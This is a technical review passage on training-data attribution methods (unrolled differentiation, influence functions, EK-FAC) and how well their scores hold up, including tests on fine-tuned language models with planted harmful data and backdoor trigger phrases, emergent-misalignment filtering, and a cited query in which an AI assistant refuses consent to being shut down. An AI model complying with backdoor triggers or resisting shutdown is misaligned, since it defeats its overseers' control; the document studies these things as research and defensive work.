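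### Following the training run: SOURCE

Influence functions use only the finished weights, so they can't distinguish an example from the start of training from one near the end. Unrolled differentiation instead follows the effect of an example through the optimizer's steps. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), batch size $B$ and learning rate $\eta_k$ at step $k$, downweighting an example with gradient $g_k$ changes the weights by $\eta_k g_k/B$ when the example appears. Each later step $t$ multiplies that change by $I - \eta_t H_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian on that step's batch. The total effect on the final weights after $T$ steps is

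$$\sum_{k} \frac{\eta_k}{B}\,(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I - \eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\, g_k$$

where the sum covers the steps at which the example appears. The formula requires neither a single optimum nor finished training. Running it backwards requires the weights from every step, though, and in 2024 Bae and colleagues knew of no model above 300,000 parameters to which anyone had applied it exactly.

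Their method, SOURCE, replaces the full history with a handful of checkpoints, six in most of their experiments. It divides training into segments, usually three, and assumes that the average gradient and Hessian stay constant within each. For a segment of $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, a direction with curvature $\sigma$ then contributes the gradient multiplied by

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

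The classical influence formula multiplies by $1/\sigma$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $K = 100$, both formulas give 0.1 in a steep direction with $\sigma = 10$. In a flat direction with $\sigma = 0.01$, the classical formula gives 100 but SOURCE gives 9.5, because a hundred steps are too few for the weights to travel that far. Damping the classical formula by $1/(\eta K) = 0.1$, the value that matches a warm start of the same length, gives 9.1.

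Later segments also erase part of an earlier effect. Over another hundred steps, a change in a direction with curvature 0.5 shrinks to $e^{-5}$ (0.7%) of its size, while a change in the flat direction keeps 90%. Accounting for this shrinkage lets SOURCE attribute a model's behaviour to data from an early training stage.

When scores came from a single training run, SOURCE had a higher LDS on regression, image, text-classification and language-modelling tasks than TRAK, TracIn, EK-FAC influence functions and a comparison of hidden representations. When scores were averaged over ten runs, it had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. The largest model was a 120-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles.

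Bae and colleagues also designed two tests in which they expected influence functions to do poorly. In the first, they corrupted 30% of the labels or target values in two small datasets and stopped training after three epochs. Influence functions did worse than TracIn there, although they had done better on the fully trained networks. In the second, they trained on one dataset and then on another, and predicted the effect of removing examples from the first dataset. SOURCE did best in both tests, and a single run of it typically beat the averaged versions of its competitors.

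Both situations resemble how developers build chat models, since they stop pretraining before convergence and then fine-tune. However, the two-stage tests used an MLP on rotated digits and a pretrained ResNet-50 on small image datasets. They support the idea that a method should follow the stages of training, but they don't show how well SOURCE would do this for a language model.

The advantage of unrolling should shrink as training goes on. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the unrolled effect approaches the classical influence formula plus a component in directions with no curvature. The proof assumes that the learning rate decays suitably, that the weights settle at a local minimum, and that the removed example's gradient has no component in the flat directions there. It does not assume a single optimum, so it justifies influence functions in neural networks better than the original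 derivation does. On a small regression network, the correlation between the unrolled and influence-function predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training. A language model that stops training while its loss is still falling does not meet the theorem's conditions.

### What a near-perfect score would assume

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also class MAGIC as an unrolling method. Ilyas and Engstrom presented it in 2025 as "near-optimal" attribution. A derivative through one training run treats the initialization and the batch order as fixed. If the retrained models share them, the seed no longer adds noise and the ceiling on the LDS rises towards 1. A method can get near that ceiling only if the removed subset is also small enough for a linear approximation to predict the effect of removing it.

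Such a score would be informative about one run but could still be a poor guide to what happens when a developer removes the data and trains with a new seed. Suppose that the average effects of different examples have a standard deviation of 1, and that the effect in any particular run departs from the average with a standard deviation of 2. Perfect scores for one run then have a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{1 + 4} \approx 0.45$ with the average effects. Averaging perfect scores from ten runs raises the correlation to $1/\sqrt{1 + 4/10} \approx 0.85$. An LDS of 0.95 with fixed seeds and an LDS of 0.4 with new seeds therefore measure different things, and the lower score may come from a harder test.

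### Where unrolled scores go wrong

With the seed fixed, any remaining error comes almost entirely from the method. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* to study errors in trajectory-based attribution, their name for methods that follow the training run. For their reference value, they deleted an example from a single training step, repeated the rest of the run as recorded, and measured the change in the loss. This is narrower than leave-one-out retraining because an example that appears in several epochs keeps its influence through its other appearances.

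Most existing formulas assume SGD, but developers train nearly all modern language models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients and their squares. Removing an example changes those averages too. SOURCE has a version for such optimizers, but it treats the rescaling as constant within each segment. Deng and colleagues' main result is a formula that accounts for the changes in both averages.

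The table gives the Spearman correlation with the reference value, first for the AdamW formula and then for the SGD formula. The researchers trained all the models with AdamW.

| Model and data | Highest learning rate tested | Lowest learning rate tested |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 0.21, 0.08 | 0.79, 0.72 |
| CNN, MNIST | 0.09, 0.02 | 0.79, 0.53 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.73, 0.37 | 0.84, 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.28, 0.16 | 0.67, 0.33 |

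The correct optimizer helps in every case, but the learning rate matters at least as much. For the small CNN, the correlation ranges from 0.09 to 0.79 with the same architecture and formula. The derivation uses a linear approximation at each training step, so larger steps make each error bigger and longer runs accumulate more errors. Deng and colleagues confirmed on the MLP and the CNN that rankings were more accurate for examples from late in training, when few steps remained.

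So the size of a network is a poor guide to how well these scores will work. They worked better on GPT-2 than on the MLP at the highest learning rate tested for each, although GPT-2's highest rate was ten times lower. They worked less well on Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters fine-tuned on instructions, than on GPT-2 despite even lower learning rates, but the data and training setup also differed. A correlation from a short run at a low learning rate is no reason to expect the same from a long pretraining run, even for the same model. At the lowest rates, the model may also have learned hardly anything from the data.

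Deng and colleagues derived an error estimate that requires no retraining, and its correlation with the true size of the error in the weights was between 0.83 and 0.89. If this correlation holds in larger models, users could at least use the estimate to identify which scores to distrust.

### Groups: the right order and the wrong size

Every subset in an LDS test is a group, so the LDS depends on how well single effects add up. The 2019 study of group effects by Koh and colleagues found that predicted and actual effects could correlate strongly even when the predictions were badly wrong in size. In the earlier example of a mean, removing two of the four numbers changed it by twice the summed prediction. For $k$ of $n$ numbers, the factor is

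$$\frac{n}{n - k}$$

Removing 1% of the data makes the prediction only about 1% too small. Removing a random half makes it too small by a factor of 2, but the factor is the same for every half, so the LDS is still 1.

The order can change when groups differ in size. Suppose the predicted effect is 1.0 for a website with 10% of the data and 0.8 for a website with 50%, while the actual effects are about 1.1 and 1.6. A developer deciding which website to drop from the training data would choose the wrong one, even though the scores have a perfect LDS on subsets of equal size. In a neural network, the error may not follow such a simple rule. A developer who needs to know how much a model will change, rather than which change is larger, can't learn that from the LDS.

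Duplicated text is a more serious problem for anyone concerned with copyright or privacy. If a passage appears ten times in the training data, a random half of the data has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing none of the copies. A test with 100 subsets has only a 9% chance of including such a subset, so it provides almost no evidence about what would happen if the developer removed the passage completely.

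### A high LDS can miss the most important examples

The LDS barely tests whether a method finds the most influential examples. Across random halves of the training data, each example contributes to the variance of the output in proportion to the square of its effect. Suppose a query depends on 10,000 ordinary examples whose effects have a standard deviation of 1, and ten important ones with an effect of 10 each. Together, the ordinary examples contribute ten times as much variance as the important ones. If a method scored the ordinary examples perfectly but gave all ten important ones a zero, its predictions would still have a correlation of 0.95 with the outputs, leaving aside training noise.

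Conversely, if the ten important examples have an effect of 100 each, a method that finds only those ten and gives every other example a score of zero also reaches an LDS of 0.95. Methods with the same LDS can therefore produce either useful or useless lists of top examples.

Real methods also disagree about individual examples. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues compared the scores of the two methods with the highest LDS, TRAK and datamodels. The rank correlation was only 0.26 across the training images that datamodels gave a non-zero weight, even when TRAK used 100 models. The correlation between influence functions and datamodels was 0.03.

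Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining is a better test for this purpose. For 100 correctly classified test examples on each of several tasks, Bae and colleagues removed the training examples that each method ranked highest, retrained, and checked whether the new models misclassified the test example. Removing the examples SOURCE ranked highest caused more errors than removing those chosen by the other methods, including on CIFAR-10, where SOURCE did not have the highest averaged LDS. The test required up to 1,800 retrained models for each method and task.

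Park and colleagues did a similar test with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, trained on MS COCO. Removing the 400 training pairs that TRAK ranked highest, less than 0.5% of the data, lowered the similarity between a target image and its caption by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 pairs most similar to the target according to CLIP lowered it by only 0.11, and removing those TracIn ranked highest had no significant effect. TRAK therefore found pairs that contributed to the association between image and caption, beyond just resembling the target. However, the test removed all 400 pairs together, so the effect could come from a few dozen of them, anywhere in the list.

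## Checking fine-tuned language models with labelled or planted examples

Few researchers have the computing resources for a thorough removal test on a language model with 7 billion parameters, because it takes hundreds of training runs. Testing with labelled or planted examples takes a single run. A researcher might mix harmful answers into harmless fine-tuning data, fine-tune the model, and check whether influence functions rank the harmful answers among the most influential examples for a harmful output.

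Two measures usually summarize the result. Top-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the highest-ranked example is of the right kind. Coverage is the same measure that Kwon and colleagues reported as recall. If the data contains 20 harmful examples, for instance, coverage is the share of the top 20 that are harmful. On both measures, a random ranking's average score equals the share of the data that is of the right kind, so it would average 8% if 8% of the data were harmful.

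### Three tasks on two seven-billion-parameter models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran this test on the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, fine-tuned with LoRA at rank 4. They compared gradient similarity, LiSSA and DataInf with representation similarity, which measures how close the model's final-layer activations at the last token are for two texts. Representation similarity doesn't need gradients or a Hessian.

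The training data for the first task combined 20 harmful requests and answers with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on a mix raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 0.24% to about 90%, while fine-tuning on harmless examples alone raised it only to 0.48%. The second task was to match each query with training examples of the same class. The classes were five emotions, ten sentence transformations or ten types of arithmetic problem. The third task used a backdoor, a phrase that makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. A training example counted as correct only if it contained the same phrase as the query.

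The training sets were small, with 40 to 250 examples for the harmful mixes, 750 for emotions, and 900 each for sentence transformations and arithmetic. The table gives top-1 accuracy and then coverage on Llama-2-7B, in per cent. The guessing levels for the backdoor assume that one group has no phrase and is the same size as each of the others, as the paper's examples suggest.

| Task | Guessing | Gradient similarity | DataInf | Representation similarity |
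|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 50 | 95.0, 65.4 | 92.5, 58.8 | 97.5, 97.9 |
| Harmful examples, 25% | 25 | 29.2, 32.8 | 52.5, 24.0 | 97.5, 49.7 |
| Harmful examples, 8% | 8 | 0.1, 13.4 | 7.3, 13.6 | 97.7, 51.3 |
| Emotions | 20 | 26.7, 23.3 | 33.2, 27.5 | 88.5, 48.0 |
| Sentence transformations | 10 | 14.0, 12.6 | 39.0, 24.4 | 100, 98.3 |
| Arithmetic | 10 | 98.0, 85.1 | 99.0, 85.2 | 100, 100 |
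| Backdoor, one phrase | 50 | 72.0, 73.0 | 73.0, 76.0 | 100, 99.9 |
| Backdoor, five phrases | 17 | 42.6, 24.8 | 26.0, 26.9 | 100, 91.3 |

LiSSA's results were close to gradient similarity's in nearly every test. Representation similarity did best in every test, and the influence methods came close to it only on arithmetic.

Guessing would score 50% on the evenly mixed set, which makes the 95% for gradient similarity less impressive. Gradient similarity's coverage on that set is also only 15 points above chance. On Mistral-7B with 8% harmful examples, representation similarity's top example was harmful for 96% of queries, but its coverage was only 16.1%, or about three of the 20 harmful examples. Someone using it to clean the dataset would have missed most of them.

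Uninformative scores would give an accuracy near the 8% expected from guessing, so an accuracy of 0.1% means that something must push harmless examples to the top for almost every query. The most likely cause is the length of their gradients. A dot product multiplies the two gradients' lengths by the cosine of the angle between them. If the query's gradient has length 1, a harmless example with a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 scores 2.0, while a harmful one with length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9. In one case from Li and colleagues, gradient similarity and LiSSA both traced advice on a financial crime to an explanation of linear regression. Using the cosine alone would remove the effect of length, but they did not include that version.

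### The conflict with DataInf's own result

Li and colleagues took the sentence transformations and the arithmetic problems from Kwon and colleagues, and both papers list the same ten transformations. Yet Kwon and colleagues reported a recall of 0.997 for DataInf on the sentence transformations, while Li and colleagues reported 0.244. The table compares the two datasets, using the version of the arithmetic problems that includes reasoning.

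| Model | Sentence transformations: gradient similarity, DataInf | Arithmetic: gradient similarity, DataInf |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat (Kwon and colleagues) | 0.985, 0.997 | 0.258, 0.996 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat (Li and colleagues) | 0.126, 0.244 | 0.851, 0.852 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (Li and colleagues) | 0.282, 0.211 | 0.749, 0.680 |

Gradient similarity's results changed even more than DataInf's, falling from nearly perfect to close to chance on the sentence transformations and rising from poor to good on arithmetic. Gradient similarity doesn't use a Hessian, so errors in DataInf's Hessian approximation can't be the main reason for the conflict. Either the gradients or the way of ranking them must differ.

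The papers describe different rankings. Kwon and colleagues computed recall from signed scores, with the most helpful examples first. Li and colleagues write that a larger absolute value means a more influential example, which puts strongly harmful examples at the top too. Suppose a two-class model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a query's true class, 0.9 to the label of a training example from the same class, and 0.5 to the label of one from the other class. If the model represents all three texts identically, the dot products of the gradients with respect to the two outputs are 0.08 for the same-class example and −0.4 for the other. The same-class example therefore ranks first by signed score but last by absolute value.

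If the later paper's measures were computed as described, the ranking rule could account for much of the drop on sentence transformations. This would be easy to check by sorting the same scores again. But the rule can't easily explain why gradient similarity improved so much on arithmetic.

Training length is a less promising explanation. Kwon and colleagues trained for 25 epochs in batches of 64, and Li and colleagues for up to 10 epochs in batches of 24. With 900 examples, that is about 350 and 375 steps, unless Li and colleagues' run stopped early. The models could still have fitted the data to different degrees, because each example appeared more often over 25 epochs and the learning rates may have differed. According to DataInf's error bound, the lower LoRA rank, 4 instead of 8, should have helped.

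The prompts may matter more. The examples shown in the later paper lack the chatbot names that made the original classes easy to recognize. If all the prompts lacked them, the task was harder, although representation similarity still found over 98% of the right class. The original arithmetic prompts had no names either, so this doesn't explain the improvement there either. The remaining differences are model size and the 8-bit weights that Kwon and colleagues used.

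No published experiment changes these factors one at a time, so neither 0.997 nor 0.244 is a safe guess for a third model, even one trained on the same 900 sentences.

### A damped Hessian is not close to the identity where it matters

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the poor results. The first is that the Hessian of a LoRA model has a low rank compared with its size, so that after damping, its inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by $\lambda$. Influence functions would then reduce to gradient similarity. Their theorem puts the error of this approximation at about

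$$\left\|(H + \lambda I)^{-1} - \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\right\| \approx \frac{\|H\|}{\lambda^2}$$

The proof expands the inverse as a series in $H/\lambda$ and drops the later terms. That series converges only if every eigenvalue of $H$ is smaller than the damping, and a low rank doesn't guarantee this. Along a direction with eigenvalue $h$, the true damped inverse is $1/(h + \lambda)$. With $h = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that is 0.099, but the identity approximation gives 10, about a hundred times too large. The theorem's formula gives an error of 1,000 here, so it doesn't support the conclusion either.

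In a model with many more parameters than examples, most directions are flat, and along those the approximation is exact. A picture of the inverse therefore looks like an identity matrix, as it does in the paper's simulations. But the training gradients don't lie along the flat directions. The matrix used in these methods is the average of $g_i g_i^\top$ over the training gradients $g_i$, so for any direction $u$ of length 1 the curvature is

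$$u^\top G u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (u^\top g_i)^2$$

If this is zero, every training gradient is perpendicular to $u$. The approximation is exact only where no training gradient points.

In Llama-2-7B, a rank-4 LoRA matrix has 16,384 parameters, and 900 training examples give at most 900 non-zero eigenvalues. Kwon and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of the average eigenvalue, counting the zeros. If Li and colleagues kept this setting, as their use of DataInf's recommended values suggests, the non-zero eigenvalues are on average at least 182 times the damping. A few very large eigenvalues may account for most of that average, but such a high ratio makes it unlikely that the inverse scales all directions alike.

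The Hessian-based methods more likely resembled gradient similarity because neither DataInf nor ten steps of LiSSA uses much of the Hessian. The experiment didn't include a method with a more accurate inverse, which might have done better or worse.

The comparison by Schoenegger and Roth also counts against the identity explanation. On LoRA models with up to 8 billion parameters, Hessian-adjusted scores had a negligible rank correlation with plain gradient similarity. If the inverse Hessian were nearly constant, the two rankings would have been almost the same. Schoenegger and Roth also found that one set of scores could predict the pairwise order in the other, but their test fits a separate coefficient for each query. Because that coefficient can be negative, the test also counts a reversed order as predictable.

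### Convergence and the size of the parameter change

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* gives uncertain convergence as its second explanation for the failures. As fine-tuning went on, the accuracy of DataInf and gradient similarity fluctuated together, while that of representation similarity stayed high. The explanation is plausible because examples the model already fits have small gradients, so the few poorly fitted ones can dominate the ranking. But unfinished training alone can't explain the failures, because the researchers used the same kind of fine-tuning for arithmetic, where the top-ranked example was correct for 98% of queries.

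Their third explanation is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on harmless data and on harmful data each moved its weights by a distance of 0.13, but the harmless data changed the rate of harmful answers by 0.24 percentage points and the harmful data changed it by 90.71.

This shows that distance is a poor guide to behaviour, but an influence score for a query doesn't use distance. It multiplies the predicted change in parameters by the query gradient, so only movement along that gradient counts. If the query gradient is (1, 0), a move of (0.13, 0) changes the loss by about 0.13, while an equally long move of (0, 0.13) leaves it unchanged. The reported distance of 0.18 between the harmless and harmful models fits this explanation, since two perpendicular moves of 0.13 would put them that far apart. Testing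 the explanation would require measuring movement along the query gradients, but the paper reports only overall distances.

A narrower and stronger objection is that the query loss measures how probable one particular text is, while a safety researcher usually cares about a tendency that could appear in many texts. A training example could make the model give dangerous advice more often without making one exact answer much more probable.

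### Are examples of the same class the most influential?

All the figures in the first table depend on the assumption that the training examples that share the query's class or trigger phrase influenced the model's output most. There is good evidence that the harmful examples were influential as a group, because they changed the model's behaviour and the harmless ones did not. But each harmful example may not have been influential individually. Removing one of 20 similar examples may have almost no effect, and a harmless example that taught the model to write numbered lists could matter more for the wording of a particular answer.

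The assumption is weaker for the backdoors with several phrases. A training example with a different phrase also teaches the model to comply with harmful requests, so it may well have influenced the query, but the test counts it as an error.

This design favours representation similarity because the correct answers are defined by similarity of content, which is what the method measures. The method would also give a high score to a similar text that the model had never been trained on, so its score can't by itself indicate an effect of training. The 97.7% result therefore doesn't measure how well representation similarity finds causes, though this advantage doesn't explain why the influence methods scored below chance.

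Besides checking labels, Li and colleagues ran an experiment in which they combined the examples each method ranked highest for the validation queries, fine-tuned new models on each method's combined set, and measured their accuracy. On emotions and sentence transformations, the sets chosen by representation similarity produced more accurate models than those chosen by influence methods. On arithmetic, models trained on any of the sets were about as accurate as those trained on the full data.

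This is better evidence for representation similarity than the retrieval scores are, because it measures an effect of training. However, it tests which examples are enough to teach a task, not the effect of removing them from the full dataset. It also favours methods that select varied examples. If the same few examples rank at the top for every query because their gradients are large, the combined set will be small and may lack whole classes. The comparison did not include a random subset, which would have shown how much of the difference comes from variety alone.

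A direct test, retraining with each example left out in turn, would have been feasible. The smallest harmful mix had 40 examples, so the test would have needed 40 runs of about 100 training steps each (50 epochs in batches of 24), plus repeats to average out the noise.

### A larger benchmark with harder distractors

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *DATE-LM*, that addresses some of these problems. For its safety task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. They confirmed that models trained with the unsafe examples behaved less safely than models trained without them. They then used held-out unsafe examples as queries to test methods including gradient similarity with and without length normalization, DataInf, EK-FAC and representation similarity.

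A second version of the task adds distractors, which are harmful requests like those in the unsafe examples but followed by safe answers such as refusals. A good influence score should separate the two, since training on a refusal should make a harmful answer less likely. Attribution methods performed substantially worse on this version, so much of their success on the easier one probably came from recognizing the topic or style of the request.

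Jiao and colleagues also tested data selection for fine-tuning. Each method chose examples from Tülu 3, a large collection of instructions with answers, to improve a model's results on a specific test of knowledge, mathematics or reasoning. The researchers then trained on the chosen examples and measured the results, which requires no labels. The benchmark also covers tracing facts to their sources. No method was consistently best across all tasks, and in some applications a simple baseline matched or beat the attribution methods. For example, a language model used as a classifier could find unsafe data as well as the attribution methods did. This supports the warning in Li and colleagues' results about missing baselines, but not their general claim that influence functions fail.

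### Weak scores can still be useful for filtering

In their paper on *Bergson*, an open-source library for data attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared several methods' predictions with the results of retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times, and computed the LDS for 50 queries. MAGIC scored 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18.

Even an LDS as low as 0.26 can be enough for filtering. If effects add up and follow a normal distribution, noise is negligible, and the scores have a correlation of 0.26 with the true effects, then the top 10% of examples by score have true effects about 0.45 standard deviations above the mean on average. Removing the top 500 of 5,000 examples would then change the output by about 225 more than removing an average set of 500, measured in standard deviations of a single example's effect. In the same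 units, the standard deviation across random sets of 500 is only about 22. Any single example near the top of the list could still be unimportant.

Filtering also makes tests on larger models practical, because it needs only a few retrained models. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly biology text related to biosecurity, and used MAGIC to score each token for its effect on a biosecurity test. They then retrained without the 10% of tokens with the highest scores. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. The high-scoring tokens clearly mattered as a group. A comparison with a classifier or a keyword search would have shown whether finding them required attribution.

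An earlier paper by Jaburi and colleagues, *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (2025), made that kind of comparison. Emergent misalignment is a broad change for the worse in a model's behaviour after fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as incorrect medical advice. According to Quirke and colleagues, the researchers replaced the usual query loss with one based on graded outputs. The model answers a prompt several times, another language model gives each answer $y_i$ a score $r_i$ for how misaligned it is, and the query gradient is, in simplified form,

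$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\, \nabla \log p(y_i)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. This gradient points towards misaligned answers in general and away from acceptable ones, so the result depends less on the wording of a single text. Filtering the training data with these scores reduced misalignment as much as filtering with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, and sometimes more. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, lists the work as a withdrawn conference submission, so the result deserves some caution.

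### Scoring a trait instead of a text

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, change the query in another way. They start from a direction $v$ in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or flattery. In the influence formula, they replace the loss on the query with the strength of the activation along that direction. Up to a sign and a constant, the score becomes

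$$\nabla_\theta \big(v^\top a(q, \theta)\big)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

where $a(q, \theta)$ is the activation at one layer when the model processes the query. They approximate the Hessian with EK-FAC.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves were extreme opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code, and maths answers with mistakes. Each method ranked the training examples. Those at the top or the bottom were then removed, the model was fine-tuned again with LoRA, and another language model rated the trait being studied, such as malice, from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait score in every setting. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model more malicious than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the malice score was about 1 for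 the full dataset and about ten times as high for the selected examples.

Ordinary influence functions therefore worked in these tests, on models about as large as those of Li and colleagues. Concept Influence worked better on all four datasets. But half the examples in each dataset were bad, and influence methods also did well at that proportion in the harmful-data task. These results don't show that the methods would find bad examples that make up 1% of the data.

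Kowal and colleagues also tried two methods that use neither a Hessian nor parameter gradients. A vector filter takes the dot product of $v$ with a training example's activation. Projection difference first subtracts the activation for the answer the model would have given anyway, so that examples count only if they differ from its present behaviour. The vector filter scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds and projection difference took 142 seconds, while either influence method took about 1,160, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. Both new methods did well when the training data resembled the evaluation. On maths mistakes, which look nothing like malice, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, and the influence methods were more reliable. Influence scores would be most useful in cases like this, because reading the data wouldn't reveal the problem.

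The simple vector filter did best on more realistic data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a set of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on the full dataset raised a measure of conversational ability from 38 to 67 and the malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same conversational ability and a malice score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on very small selections, but the difference was within the margin of error. It did better when the selection exceeded 10% of the data.

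*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) offers evidence that influence scores can capture something that labels miss. The study graded training examples with a rubric that covered how wrong and how assertive the advice was. These grades correlated somewhat with the influence scores, but filtering by influence changed the misalignment of retrained models more effectively than filtering by the rubric. The study found no convincing account of what set the influential examples apart, and the highest- and lowest-ranked examples differed from model to model. Because it did not retrain models to test individual examples, it could not establish whether those differences were real or came from how it computed the scores.

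## Checking pretrained language models

Influence scores are hardest to check for pretraining data. The corpus is too large to label, a single document has almost no measurable effect, and only small models are practical to retrain. When Grosse and colleagues scored pretraining text for four language models in 2023, they could compare the scores with the PBRF only on the smallest, which had 810 million parameters. The others had 6.4, 22 and 52 billion. Later studies have checked scores against text that states a known fact and, for much smaller models, against the results of retraining.

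### EK-FAC step by step

A linear layer multiplies an input vector $a$ of length $M$ by a weight matrix to produce an output of length $P$. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, the gradient for the weights is $\delta a^\top$. With $M = 1{,}000$ and $P = 4{,}000$, the layer has 4 million weights, and its block of the Gauss-Newton Hessian has 16 trillion entries. EK-FAC replaces this block with an approximation.

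1. Treat each layer separately and ignore interactions between layers.
2. Run the model on training text, but sample each token to be predicted from the model's own probabilities. Average $aa^\top$ to get a matrix $A$, and $\delta\delta^\top$ to get a matrix $S$. Together they have 17 million entries.
3. Approximate the block by the Kronecker product $A \otimes S$, which multiplies every entry of $A$ by the whole of $S$. This is exact if inputs and output gradients are independent.
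4. Find the eigenvectors of $A$ and of $S$. Each pair, one from $A$ and one from $S$, gives an eigenvector of the product, 4 million in all. Call the matrix of these eigenvectors $Q$.
5. Discard the product's eigenvalues. For each eigenvector, use the average squared gradient along it instead. K-FAC skips this step.

To apply the damped inverse to a query gradient $v$, one rotates it into the new directions, divides each component by its eigenvalue plus the damping, and rotates back:

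$$(G + \lambda I)^{-1} v \approx Q\,(\Lambda + \lambda I)^{-1} Q^\top v, \qquad \Lambda_{ii} = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q^\top g)_i^2\big]$$

Here $g$ is a gradient from step 2. The influence score is the dot product of the result with a training gradient. Grosse and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue.

The fifth step matters when large inputs tend to occur with small output gradients. Take a layer with a single weight and two equally common tokens. One token has input 1 and output gradient 3, and the other has input 3 and output gradient 1. The weight's gradient is 3 for both tokens, so its average square is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input by the average squared output gradient, which are both 5, and gets 25. Without damping, its scores would be 36% of the correct size.

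In a transformer, the gradient of a training sequence is a sum over its tokens, 512 of them in these experiments. The average square of that sum is 512 times that of one token if the tokens' gradients are independent, and 512² times if they are identical. Real text falls between these extremes, and the ratio probably varies by direction, since a topic persists across a passage while grammatical roles change from word to word. Grosse and colleagues computed $A$ and $S$ as though the tokens were independent, but measured the eigenvalues on the gradients of whole sequences.

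The slow step of EK-FAC runs only once per model, whereas LiSSA has to run again for every query. Most of the remaining compute goes to the training gradients, and computing them for the whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fitted in memory, and scored all of them in one pass over at least 10 million sequences. For some queries they instead scored only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. They warn that this shortcut misses the most interesting cases, in which the influential text has few words in common with the query.

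### What the PBRF check covered

The small networks in the check were MLPs with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and two regression datasets, and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. For each of ten test examples, Grosse and colleagues scored 500 random training examples with EK-FAC, LiSSA and gradient similarity, and computed the Pearson correlation of each method's scores with the PBRF. They then ran a similar test on the 810-million-parameter model with five queries, including a sentence about how economists measure inflation and an AI assistant's plan for making paperclips.

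On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA had higher correlations with the PBRF than gradient similarity did, so using the Hessian improves agreement even on a language model. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA in far less time, which makes it a good replacement.

The check is much weaker evidence about the top of the ranking, which is the part people read. In a separate analysis of how the scores are distributed, Grosse and colleagues looked at the top 500 of more than 5 million sequences, or about 0.01%. If the 500 sequences in the language-model test were chosen at random, as they were for the small networks, there was only about a 5% chance that they included any from the top 0.01%.

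The method also changed slightly between the checked model and the largest one. To save memory on the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues split $A$ and $S$ into two blocks each and ignored the entries outside them. On the 810-million-parameter model, this only slightly lowered the correlation with full EK-FAC.

### Influential text looks different in larger models

Comparing the top sequences across model sizes gave the most striking results. One query was an AI assistant's answer refusing to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, all of the top 20 sequences shared short strings of tokens with the query, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science fiction passage in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death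 in a desert.

Other queries showed the same change. For a word problem about selling clips, one of the small model's top sequences came from a court case about the clips on a lift, while the large model's top sequences worked through mathematical problems. For the paperclip plan, the small model's list included a text that kept repeating the word "paper", while the large model's list was almost entirely articles about the dangers of powerful AI. Queries about simple facts were an exception, because even the small model's top sequences often contained the information needed to complete the sentence.

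Grosse and colleagues also translated two English queries into Korean and Turkish, then measured how much the English sequences that ranked highest for the original queries influenced the translated ones. These sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

Grosse and colleagues favour the interpretation that larger models generalize more abstractly. This is plausible, but the PBRF check doesn't help establish it. The check included only one language model, the one whose top sequences look superficial, so it can't show whether the thematic matches at 52 billion parameters are accurate. The choice of examples also makes the scores look a little better. Sequences whose influence was concentrated on a few tokens often looked irrelevant, so the researchers marked them as spurious and usually left them out. They say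 it is still unclear whether such sequences come from errors in the algorithm or from real influence.

Paid readers also judged the top sequences for seven queries and found most of them relevant. But relevance is a weak test, since a search engine would return relevant text too.

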